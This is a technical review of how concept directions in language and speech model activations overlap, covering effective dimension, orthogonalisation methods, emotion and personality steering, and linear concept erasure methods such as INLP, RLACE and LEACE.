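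With only nine stories per emotion, the individual vectors probably contain a lot of noise, so a participation ratio computed from them would probably be too high. The valence axis is easier to estimate because it pools information from all 171 emotions.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) used the same list of emotions on alias3-micro, a 4-billion-parameter cybersecurity model, which wrote its own 360 stories per emotion. At layer 21 of 32, the first two axes accounted for 38.6% and 18.2% of the variance. This implies a participation ratio between 3.8 and 5.5, which is lower than the range for Gemma-2-27B. The cybersecurity training is probably not the reason, because the shares were similar in the general model that alias3-micro was built from. The difference could come from the model's size or from its stories.

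### Eight reasoning personas

Herrmann and colleagues studied a much smaller set of eight personas, each based on a stage in a theory of how people solve problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. For each persona, they wrote one system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and another that discouraged it. The persona's direction is the difference between the mean activations of the responses under the two prompts.

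| Model | Mean size of cosine | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.27 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.48 | 2.83 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.42 | 2.68 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.55 | 1.85 |

These participation ratios are lower than the values of 5.3, 3.1, 3.6 and 2.6 that would result if all pairs in a model had the same cosine. Part of the gap arises because the cosines are unequal and squaring gives large ones more weight. For example, the cosine between solver and verifier is 0.75 in magnitude, while the cosine between interpreter and planner is 0.18.

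But this can't easily explain the value of 1.85 for the Nemotron model. If the vectors had unit length, their cosines would need a standard deviation of about 0.41 around their mean of 0.55, so most pairs would have to be either nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular. Differences in the vectors' lengths, which the definition doesn't correct for, probably lowered the value as well.

### Random directions predicted correctness almost as well

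Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether the persona directions could predict if a model would answer a question correctly. They measured the activations along the eight directions throughout each response and trained a classifier on these measurements. As a control, they replaced the persona directions with random ones.

In Phi-4-reasoning, the classifier was right 81% of the time with persona directions and 80% with random ones. In the DeepSeek model, it was right 75% of the time with either set. The information about correctness was therefore not specific to the personas.

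The researchers link this to the low effective rank, since eight directions that span only a few dimensions may capture no more variation than a random set. That could explain why the personas had little advantage, but not why random directions worked so well. More likely, correct and incorrect responses differ along many directions, including some in which activations vary a lot, so almost any direction would pick up part of the difference.

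Random directions do much worse in some other tasks. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* used eight emotion directions to predict whether tweets were positive or negative. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. They gave 89% accuracy in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 91% in Qwen2.5-3B, while random seven-dimensional sets gave 53% and 54%. A set with few dimensions can therefore contain specific information about a concept. An important difference between the two tests is that the sentiment classifier received only one average score per direction for each text, while the correctness classifier received scores from many points in a response.

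### Can these numbers be compared?

The table shows the participation ratios together. The ranges for the emotion sets are the limits calculated from their variance shares.

| Set of directions | Model and layer | Preparation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,036 concept pairs | Qwen3-8B, layer 25 | Scaled to length 1, mean kept | 10.3 |
| 171 emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two thirds through | Neutral axes and mean removed | About 6–11 |
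| 171 emotions | Gemma-2-27B, layer 31 | Neutral axes and mean removed | 6.3–9.6 |
| 171 emotions | alias3-micro, layer 21 | Neutral axes and mean removed | 3.8–5.5 |
| 8 reasoning personas | Four models | Not scaled to length 1 | 1.85–3.74 |

The dimension estimates for the 1,036 concepts and the emotions are not directly comparable, so the small difference between them does not show that the concepts span barely more dimensions. The emotion analyses removed what all emotions have in common, and at least the one for alias3-micro gave longer vectors more weight. The concept analysis did neither. Subtracting the mean from the 1,036 directions would probably raise their participation ratio only to about 13, but the effect of vector length is harder to estimate.

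The persona values also have a ceiling of 8, so they could not have matched the 10.3 of the larger set.

### The choice of concepts

The results of *From Stories to Features* show how much the list of concepts matters, because the researchers also sorted the directions into families of similar ones. Their mean cosines in Qwen3-8B at layer 21 set an upper limit on the participation ratio that each family would have by itself:

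| Family | Concepts | Mean cosine | Highest possible participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 6.3 |

In the same model, with the same stories and method, the directions for warmth and care alone span at most 2.3 effective dimensions.

A broader list of concepts could give a higher participation ratio. This list contains concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety, including many moral and social contrasts. Suppose we added another 1,036 concepts from unrelated fields, such as chemistry and geography. If their directions had the same participation ratio but were perpendicular to the original ones, the combined value would be 20.6. The value of 10.3 therefore describes the original 1,036 contrasts and is weak evidence of how many concepts the model can represent.

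Concepts can also share dimensions because they are built from the same parts. Imagine a model that plays the board game Othello, with a separate probe direction for each of the 64 squares being empty, holding the player's disc or holding the opponent's. These 192 directions could span up to 128 dimensions, since the three directions for each square span at most two. But suppose we could rebuild every direction by multiplying each of eight numbers that describe the square by each of two that describe its state, then applying the same linear map to the 16 products. This is called a tensor-product representation. The 192 directions would then span at most 16 dimensions. The low dimension would come from the structure of the board, and wouldn't mean that any two squares had similar directions.

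### Stories and preprocessing

Synthetic stories let researchers study many concepts, but they may also add structure of their own. In the English stories of *From Stories to Features*, a simple comparison of word frequencies usually told the two sides of a concept apart. For the median pair, it ranked a story with the concept above one without it 98.6% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the directions depended on a few telltale words. For ten concepts, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns such as "place" and "thing", then recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The direction for a concept about utilitarian reasoning changed the most, with a cosine of 0.78.

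This is reassuring about individual directions, but it doesn't show that the six shared axes are independent of the stories, because both writers may describe admirable and harmful characters in similar ways throughout. A more direct test would compute the axes separately for each writer, and again for human-written texts.

Preprocessing can matter even more. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* reports that a single axis held 99.7% of the variation in activations on neutral text at the chosen layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also compares a valence direction, built from emotion vectors, with a direction for the sentiment of tweets. Projecting out the neutral axis raised the cosine between the two from 0.076 to 0.717.

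An axis that contributes heavily to all the raw vectors can make their participation ratio very low, and projecting it out can raise the ratio sharply. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-27B, where the same kind of projection removed 18% of the emotion vectors' total variance and raised the valence correlation only from 0.68 to 0.72. Reporting the participation ratio before and after the projection would show how much of a low value comes from variation also present in neutral text.

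## What happens when correlated directions are made orthogonal?

Simple algebra can make any linearly independent set of directions orthogonal, however much they overlap. This removes part of at least one direction, and estimation error makes up a larger share of what remains. Reducing the overlap has helped in some experiments, but removing it entirely has sometimes weakened steering.

### Gram–Schmidt and Löwdin's method

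The Gram–Schmidt procedure takes the directions one at a time. It keeps the first, projects it out of the second, projects both out of the third, and so on, rescaling each result to length 1. Suppose a and b are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9. We keep a and replace b with

b − 0.9a

The squared length of this remainder is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so orthogonalization removes 81% of b's squared length and leaves a vector of length √0.19, or about 0.44.

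Suppose a and b are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9a from b makes it orthogonal to a and leaves a vector of length about 0.44. The estimation error in b stays about the same size because it is nearly perpendicular to a, so relative to the shorter vector it is 1/0.44, or about 2.3 times, as large as before. The subtraction also adds 0.9 times the error in a. If both directions are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the total relative error is about 3.1 times the original.

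Noise matters even when the directions are fairly reliable. If a and b have a true cosine of 0.9 and each has a reliability of 0.9, their measured cosine will be about 0.81. After Gram–Schmidt removes the component of b along a, about half of the remaining squared length will be noise.

The result also depends on which direction comes first. If we start with b, it stays unchanged and a loses 81% of its squared length. The versions of b from the two orderings are 64 degrees apart. Gram–Schmidt is therefore most useful when there is a reason to put one concept first, for example when a researcher wants a direction for flattery without anything it shares with politeness.

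Löwdin's symmetric method, named after the quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin, treats all directions alike. If the directions are the columns of a matrix V, the new directions are the columns of

V(VᵀV)^(−1/2)

Here VᵀV is the Gram matrix G. If the directions are the rows of V, as in the earlier definition of G, the same result is G^(−1/2)V. The total squared distance between the resulting vectors and the original directions is no larger than for any other set of perpendicular unit vectors. In the example, the method rotates a and b away from each other by 32 degrees each.

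| Method | Cosine of new a with old a | Cosine of new b with old b | Error in a | Error in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt, a first | 1 | 0.44 | 1× | 3.1× |
| Gram–Schmidt, b first | 0.44 | 1 | 3.1× | 1× |
| Löwdin | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.3× | 2.3× |

The squares of the two error factors add up to about 10.5 in every row, so the method only affects which directions get the extra noise.

### Removing a shared component or penalising overlap

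A third method finds the axis s that captures the most squared length across all the directions and projects it out of each one. This usually doesn't make the directions perpendicular. For a and b, s lies halfway between them, and removing it leaves two exactly opposite vectors, so their cosine goes from 0.9 to −1.

With three unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are equal and positive, the shared axis lies along their sum, so the three remainders add up to zero. If each remainder has length L and each pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

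3L² + 6L²c = 0

so c = −0.5. For k such vectors, the cosine is −1/(k − 1), the same value that unrelated concept means have after one subtracts their average.

The fourth method trains all the directions together with a penalty on overlap. Erogullari and colleagues add the following term to the usual loss for fitting each concept:

α × (sum of squared entries of G − I)

I is the identity matrix, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For unit vectors, the penalty equals 2α times the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs.

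An orthogonality penalty can make directions perpendicular without separating the concepts. Suppose a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.9, 0.44, 0), and the activations never vary along the third axis. Changing the third coordinate of a to 0.95 and that of b to −0.95 makes their inner product almost zero. But each direction still ranks the examples as before, and the correlation between their readouts is unchanged. The loss for fitting the concepts can discourage such solutions, depending on its form.

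### How much of a direction is unique?

The unique share of a direction is the fraction of its squared length that remains after one projects out the span of all the others. For unit vectors, the unique share of direction i is

1 / (G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where (G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the ith diagonal entry of the inverse of the Gram matrix. In the example, both a and b have a unique share of 0.19. It is also the fraction that Gram–Schmidt leaves of whichever direction comes last.

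The reciprocal, (G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, corresponds to the variance inflation factor in regression. Statisticians calculate that factor from the correlations between predictors, and it measures how many times larger a coefficient's variance is because its predictor overlaps with the others. For a and b, the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and its square root is the 2.3 in the table. Statisticians often treat values of the factor above 5 or 10 as a warning.

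The unique share detects dependence that pairwise cosines can miss. The third of the three nearly dependent vectors in the earlier example has an inflation factor of about 100, so its unique share is about 1%. However, the unique share can be high even when the effective dimension is low. It is 56% for each of the eight vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5.

However, noise counts as unique, so eight noisy measurements of a single direction can have the same unique shares. A unique share is meaningful only if it is well above the share of the direction due to noise.

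### Emotion directions in a speech model

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) tested removing a component shared by emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The study used 800 recordings each of angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral speech by ten speakers. Each emotion's direction was its mean activation minus the mean for neutral speech. Kuli added these directions at three layers while Moshi spoke emotionally neutral sentences, then used a speech classifier to estimate the probability of each emotion.

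Steering towards sadness worked well, producing an average sad score of 0.650, compared with 0.448 for real sad recordings. But steering towards anger produced speech that scored higher for happiness (0.328) than for anger (0.177). Steering towards surprise also mostly produced speech that the classifier labeled happy.

The model's activations contained the information to tell these emotions apart. At layers 8 and 24, a linear probe distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with 66% to 68% accuracy for speakers it had not been trained on, compared with 33% for guessing. This suggests the differences in means were a large part of the problem.

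Kuli computed the directions separately from two groups of five speakers and compared the groups to see how distinct the directions were. The happy direction from one group had a cosine of 0.60 with the happy direction from the other, but also 0.59 with the surprise direction. The angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with its counterpart in the other group and 0.60 with surprise. The margins were only 0.01 for happiness and 0.05 for anger, compared with 0.58 for sadness. Happy, angry and surprise, the three directions that steered poorly or spilled over into one another, were therefore barely distinguishable across speakers. This could be measured before the model generated any audio.

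If the surprise direction is about as reliable as the other two, correcting for unreliability gives a cosine of roughly 0.95 between the anger and surprise directions. The part of the anger direction that carries over to new speakers would then be almost the same as the corresponding part of the surprise direction.

Cosines between directions for different emotions were about a third lower when each direction came from a different group of speakers than when both came from all ten. Kuli attributes this difference to speaker identity. Some of it could instead come from the neutral recordings, because directions computed from the same speakers also use the same neutral mean. But that shared mean can't easily explain why anger, happiness and surprise are so similar, because the sad direction uses it too.

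### Removing half the shared component worked better than removing all of it

Kuli next computed the shared axis of all four directions. It held 61% to 64% of their total squared length at the three steered layers. At layer 24, the angry, happy and surprise directions had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with this axis, while the sad direction had a cosine of only 0.245 in magnitude. The study then removed different fractions of each direction's component along the axis and rescaled the result to its original steering strength. These are the average scores for the intended emotion:

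| Shared component kept | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing half the component made angry steering clearly better. The happy score of speech steered toward anger fell from 0.334 to 0.162, which put it below the angry score. The speech was also easier to understand, as its word error rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. The sad scores changed little, as expected for a direction mostly unrelated to the shared axis.

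Removing the whole component cut the angry score to 0.016. Kuli describes this as below the unsteered rate, but the reported angry score for unsteered speech is 0.001. Steering towards anger therefore still had a slight effect, much smaller than before.

The geometry helps explain this collapse. Complete removal changed the cosine between the angry and happy directions from 0.69 to −0.56 at layer 24. This is close to the −0.5 expected for three symmetric vectors, so it need not mean that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites. The new angry direction pointed partly away from happiness and surprise. Removal also left only about a fifth of the original direction's squared length, so rescaling the remainder to full strength amplified any noise in it.

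The reported figures are consistent with cosines of about 0.89, 0.90 and 0.94 between the shared axis and the angry, happy and surprise directions. If so, the cosine between the angry and happy directions would be about 0.22 with half of the shared component kept and −0.25 with a quarter kept. These estimates suggest that the angry direction worked best when it still overlapped slightly with the happy direction.

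They may also explain why surprise got worse. The surprise direction has a cosine of 0.94 with the shared axis, so only about 12% of its squared length lies outside that axis, which left little to steer with.

The angry score of 0.288 may be close to the highest Moshi can reach. When Kuli forced the model to reproduce real angry recordings, its output scored only 0.315. The same test gave 0.459 for surprise, so a limit on what the model can produce doesn't explain the low surprise scores.

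These results come from one compressed version of one model, and the study used a single classifier and no human listeners. The best fraction to remove also differed between emotions, so removing half is not a general rule.

### Strict orthogonality weakened personality steering

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a similar problem with directions for the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, they computed the difference in mean activations between texts labelled high and low on that trait, then combined the directions from several layers. Extraversion and openness had the highest cosine, 0.682. Neuroticism had negative cosines with all the other traits, down to −0.554 with agreeableness.

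The unique shares follow from the full table of cosines:

| Trait | Unique share | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 43% | 2.3 |
| Extraversion | 44% | 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 52% | 1.9 |
| Agreeableness | 66% | 1.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 70% | 1.4 |

The directions overlap substantially, but much less than in the example with a cosine of 0.9. Even so, Bhandari and colleagues report that making all five directions perpendicular substantially weakened steering. They decided to separate only pairs with cosines above 0.5. In their table, extraversion and openness meet this condition, as do agreeableness and neuroticism if the sign is ignored.

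They suggest that the traits share meaning that the model needs to respond coherently, and that removing it pushes activations outside their natural range. Alternatively, the steering may have been weaker. If they had used Gram–Schmidt with openness last, the new openness direction would have a cosine of about 0.65 with the old one, so a step of the same size would move activations about 35% less far along the original direction. Comparing the two directions at several steering strengths could distinguish between these explanations.

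Bhandari and colleagues also mention that results fell significantly when they separated agreeableness from openness. This is more surprising, because the two directions have a cosine of 0.373, so Gram–Schmidt would leave the second with 86% of its squared length, which should not weaken steering much. They give no figures for either drop, so the study is weak evidence about how much making directions orthogonal weakens steering.

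### Steering can stay on target without orthogonalisation

Overlapping directions don't always cause large side effects. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each end of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They call the directions approximately orthogonal, but computed them as plain differences in means, without any step to separate them. Some directions for different traits overlapped, including "nervous" and "careless".

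To test for side effects, they held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. A language model then rated the responses from 0 to 100 on both traits. These are the results at layer 20:

| Strength of compassionate vector | Agreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 98.4 | 86.1 |

Across the five layers tested, extraversion stayed within 1.2 points of its value at strength 0. On average, one unit of the compassionate vector changed agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6.

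This is good evidence that steering one trait can leave another nearly unchanged without orthogonalisation, but the test covers only one pair of traits, which may have been an easy pair. In the separate study by Bhandari and colleagues, agreeableness and extraversion had a cosine of 0.246, compared with 0.682 for extraversion and openness.

The test was also less sensitive because the outgoing vector had already raised extraversion from 45 to 85. In a separate experiment, the first unit of that vector added 39.6 points but the second added only 12.7, so a side effect on extraversion would probably have looked larger with the outgoing vector switched off.

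Feng and colleagues also subtracted the compassionate vector from the outgoing one, which kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. This goes further than Gram–Schmidt, which would subtract only enough to make the result perpendicular to the compassionate vector. Full subtraction is useful for producing an outgoing but unkind character, but not when agreeableness should stay the same.

### An orthogonality penalty for face attributes

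The most encouraging results for orthogonalisation come from image models. Erogullari and colleagues used two image classifiers and applied their penalty to directions for the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. After 300 passes through the data, the directions were almost exactly perpendicular, and the average AUROC had fallen only slightly.

In one of the models, penalty strengths (α) between 0.0001 and 1 gave nearly perpendicular directions with an average AUROC as high as without the penalty, or slightly higher. Much larger values caused AUROC to fall sharply, because the concepts then had little influence on training. The effect also differed between attributes in this model. "Pale skin" became easier to detect, while "young" lost the most accuracy.

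AUROC alone cannot show that the penalty separated the concepts, because directions can become perpendicular without changing how they rank examples. The steering experiments are better evidence. In an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" direction also added moustaches and eyeglasses to some faces. The orthogonalised direction added a necktie with fewer of these changes, although the evidence for this is only example images.

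They also ran a controlled test in which they added a printed timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the timestamp. A white box appeared in half of the photographs with a timestamp but only 10% of those without one, which made the directions for the timestamp and the box overlap.

The researchers then projected the timestamp direction out of the classifier's activations. Projecting out the ordinary direction slightly improved accuracy on images that all had timestamps, but significantly reduced it on clean images. When they projected out the orthogonalised direction instead, the classifier performed well on both. This is fairly strong evidence that orthogonalisation can reduce side effects, because the researchers had themselves created the correlation between the timestamp and the box.

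These results may differ from the Moshi results because the directions overlap for different reasons. A timestamp and a white box are unrelated, so a good timestamp direction can leave out the box entirely. But anger, happiness and surprise may share a component, such as energetic speech, that the model needs to express any of them. Orthogonalisation removes both kinds of overlap because the cosine between two directions doesn't show why they overlap.

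### Why cosines after Gram–Schmidt say nothing about the model

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* fitted directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then applied Gram–Schmidt. Afterwards, the largest cosine similarity between directions was 0.069 in magnitude. The paper concludes that orthogonality is a property of the model's geometry, not an artefact of the processing.

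Gram–Schmidt makes any linearly independent set of directions perpendicular, even if their original cosines were 0.99. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it would reduce the cosine between warmth and empathy from 0.943 to zero. Cosines near zero after Gram–Schmidt are therefore not evidence that the original directions were distinct.

The value of 0.069 also needs an explanation, since exact Gram–Schmidt should give zero apart from rounding error. The cosines may compare directions that did not go through the same correction, such as directions from different layers.

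The cosines before correction would be much more informative, but the appendix on experimental details doesn't give them, though it describes how the study trained the directions. They may well have been low, because the four concepts are quite different and each has its own contrasting examples. The study also used 5,000 examples per class, so noise is unlikely to have hidden much similarity.

Another useful measure would be the cosine between each direction and its corrected version. If every cosine were 0.99 or more after Gram–Schmidt, the original directions must have been nearly perpendicular already. A cosine of 0.44 would mean that the procedure had removed most of that direction.

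The mistake has little effect on the study's main results, because the circuit tracing used the raw differences in means rather than the corrected directions. But the circuits for two concepts could therefore overlap only because their raw directions did, and the cosines after correction cannot rule this out.

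## How do erasure methods decide which directions to remove?

Concept erasure changes the activations so that probes can no longer detect a concept in them. For a concept with two classes, it is enough to project out one direction, the difference between the class means. Logistic regression trained on the resulting activations then does no better than a constant prediction. A trained probe's weights usually point in a different direction, so projecting them out leaves part of the concept behind. Researchers who erased concepts by projecting out probe weights have removed dozens of directions when one would have been enough.

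### When can no linear probe read a concept?

A concept is linearly guarded when no linear probe predicts it with a lower average loss than a constant guess, which gives every example the same score. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as the one logistic regression uses. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the labels.

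To prove this for two classes, suppose first that the class means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. A linear probe's average score for a class is w·μ + b, where μ is the class mean, so both classes have the same average score. Giving every example that score would therefore result in an average loss no higher than the probe's.

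Now suppose the means differ. Start with a logistic regression whose weights are all zero and whose constant matches π, the share of examples with the concept. The gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights is

−Cov(x, z) = −π(1 − π)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where z is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. Because this is not zero, a small step along the difference in means lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess. The formula also shows that the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal.

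The theorem implies that an eraser that multiplies each activation by a matrix P, and perhaps adds a constant, guards a two-class concept exactly when P maps μ⁺ − μ⁻ to zero. With C classes, P must map every difference between class means to zero, and these differences span at most C − 1 dimensions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes probe weights instead:

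1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project its weight vector out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common class.

"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tested INLP on GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors, using 7,500 words associated with men, 7,500 associated with women and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. The paper concludes that gender spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

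The number of rounds doesn't support that conclusion. Each round makes one classifier useless, but it equalises the class means only if the classifier's weights point along the difference in means. If the cosine between the weights and that difference is c, the projection leaves 1 − c² of the difference's squared length. With a cosine of 0.5, 75% remains, and the next classifier can use it.

If each classifier's weights had a cosine of 0.5 with what remained of the difference in means, INLP would need about 16 rounds to reduce the squared length of that difference to 1% of its original value. With cosines of 0.9, it would need three. The concept could be the same in both cases, so the number of rounds partly measures how poorly the classifiers' weights align with the difference in means.

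A mismatch is common because, as explained earlier, probe weights also correct for correlated noise. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out another reason for support vector machines, the classifiers in the GloVe experiment. These maximize the gap between two classes, so when the classes are separable, the weights depend only on examples at the edges of the classes, while the class means depend on every example.

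### RLACE

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) revised the earlier conclusion about gender. Their method, RLACE, treats erasure as a game between a classifier and a projection that can remove only a fixed number of directions. RLACE alternates between adjusting the classifier to lower its loss and adjusting the projection to raise that loss.

Searching for a projection matrix is difficult because the average of two projection matrices is generally not a projection matrix. RLACE therefore searches the larger, convex set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. In the RLACE paper's experiments, the matrix this search found was close to a projection matrix.

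For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP would first remove the direction of the regression weights, which are that covariance multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations. These two directions generally differ, so INLP does not always find the smallest set of directions to remove.

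They also compared the methods on short biographies, which BERT, an older language model, had turned into vectors. After reducing the vectors to 300 dimensions, they erased gender and trained classifiers to predict gender and profession:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
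| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

RLACE lowered the accuracy of gender prediction to 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common gender, by removing one direction. INLP removed a third of the dimensions and lowered the accuracy of profession prediction by seven percentage points.

### Mean projection

Mean projection is an easier method based on the theorem, and it needs no classifier or game. It computes the difference between the class means and projects out that direction. The class means are then equal, so the concept is linearly guarded. For C classes, the method uses C − 1 projections.

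Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments and report that mean projection needed one projection to guard gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP did better on some tests of gender bias in word associations, but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement. This is good evidence that INLP's later rounds mostly deleted arbitrary directions.

### LEACE

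Many different matrices turn the difference in means into zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new activations. For an activation x, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean activation, and W whitens the activations. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE finds the part of the whitened activation correlated with the concept, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original activation.

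With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × wᵀ(x − μ) / wᵀδ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

and δ is the difference in means. The weights w, which point in the same direction as the discriminant weights discussed earlier, measure how much of the concept an activation contains. LEACE then subtracts a matching amount of δ. Mean projection uses δ for both steps, and INLP uses the classifier's weights for both.

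In the first section's example of four statements, a formal tone added (1, 1) and an informal tone subtracted it. The difference in means is along (1, 0), but the best classifier's weights are along (1, −1).

| Method | True, formal | True, informal | False, formal | False, informal | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0 |
| INLP, 1 round | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 |
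| INLP, 2 rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |

After one round of INLP, the class means are still (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so truth is not guarded. A second round guards it but also deletes the tone. Mean projection and LEACE guard truth in one step and keep the tone readable. LEACE returns exactly the activations that the tone alone would have produced. Belrose and colleagues use the same four points, with the coordinates swapped, to show that an orthogonal projection can change activations more than necessary.

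An orthogonal projection moves each point at a right angle to the line or plane it lands on. In the example, LEACE moves every point horizontally, along (1, 0), until it reaches the diagonal line through (1, 1). The movement meets that line at 45 degrees, so the projection is oblique. In whitened coordinates, w and δ point in the same direction, so the same operation is an orthogonal projection.

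The theorem determines which direction an eraser must remove, but not where the activations end up. LEACE maps them so that the mean squared change is as small as possible. The same map is optimal for every inner product, so the result does not depend on how we scale the coordinates.

Oblique projections can make activations longer. In the example, LEACE moves the false, formal statement from (0, 1) to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept because both projections map the same directions to zero.

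LEACE and mean projection preserve the same linear information. In the table, an invertible change of coordinates would turn (0, 1) into (1, 1) and (0, −1) into (−1, −1). A linear model refitted without regularisation therefore makes identical predictions after either method, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. The choice between them matters when the refitted model is regularised, or when the erased activations go back into a language model whose weights stay fixed.

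### One direction is enough in any dataset

The success of a single projection may reflect linear algebra rather than how language models store concepts. A reader raised this possibility in a discussion of *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, an online post about finding truth directions without labels, while questioning the claim that a single direction contains all the linearly available information.

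One illustration of this used two classes of randomly generated points rather than language model activations. The first two coordinates took values between −1 and 1, with probabilities that differed by class so that both coordinates were informative. Given the stated probabilities, a threshold on the first coordinate alone would classify 85% of points correctly, and a threshold on the second alone would classify 90%.

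The expected difference in means is (1.15, 1.225). It combines information from two coordinates but is one vector, and projecting it out makes the class means equal. The best linear classifier would then be right only 62.5% of the time, and logistic regression with unlimited data would do no better than a constant prediction.

The same argument works even if a thousand coordinates are informative, because two class means always differ by a single vector. So when one projection stops a linear probe from predicting a two-class concept, that isn't evidence that the concept is one-dimensional in the model.

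A probe that reads only the removed direction may do poorly, so it would also be misleading to say that this direction "contains" all the linear information. In the example of the four statements, projecting out (1, 0) guards truth completely, although scores along (1, 0) alone do not separate the true statements from the false ones.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied RLACE and INLP to directions for whether a model's answer is correct. It reports AUC, the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

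| Model | Before erasure | RLACE, 1 direction | INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

One suitable projection can hide any two-class concept from linear classifiers, even a concept spread over hundreds of directions. The RLACE result therefore does not confirm, as the study says it does, that the low-dimensional subspace found earlier is necessary for detecting correctness. The RLACE and INLP columns describe the same concept in the same models, so the large gap between them comes from the methods. This means the INLP column is not evidence of a higher dimension either.

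### Testing whether a model uses a concept

Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model needs a property, such as part of speech, for its main task. In amnesic probing, they erase the property from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs the task. The test works only if erasure removes little other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE in three cases. One of its two controls replaced the concept's directions with random ones. In two of the three cases, the random projections harmed the main task more than INLP did, so there was no evidence that the model especially needed the property INLP removed. Random projections never did more harm than mean projection or LEACE.

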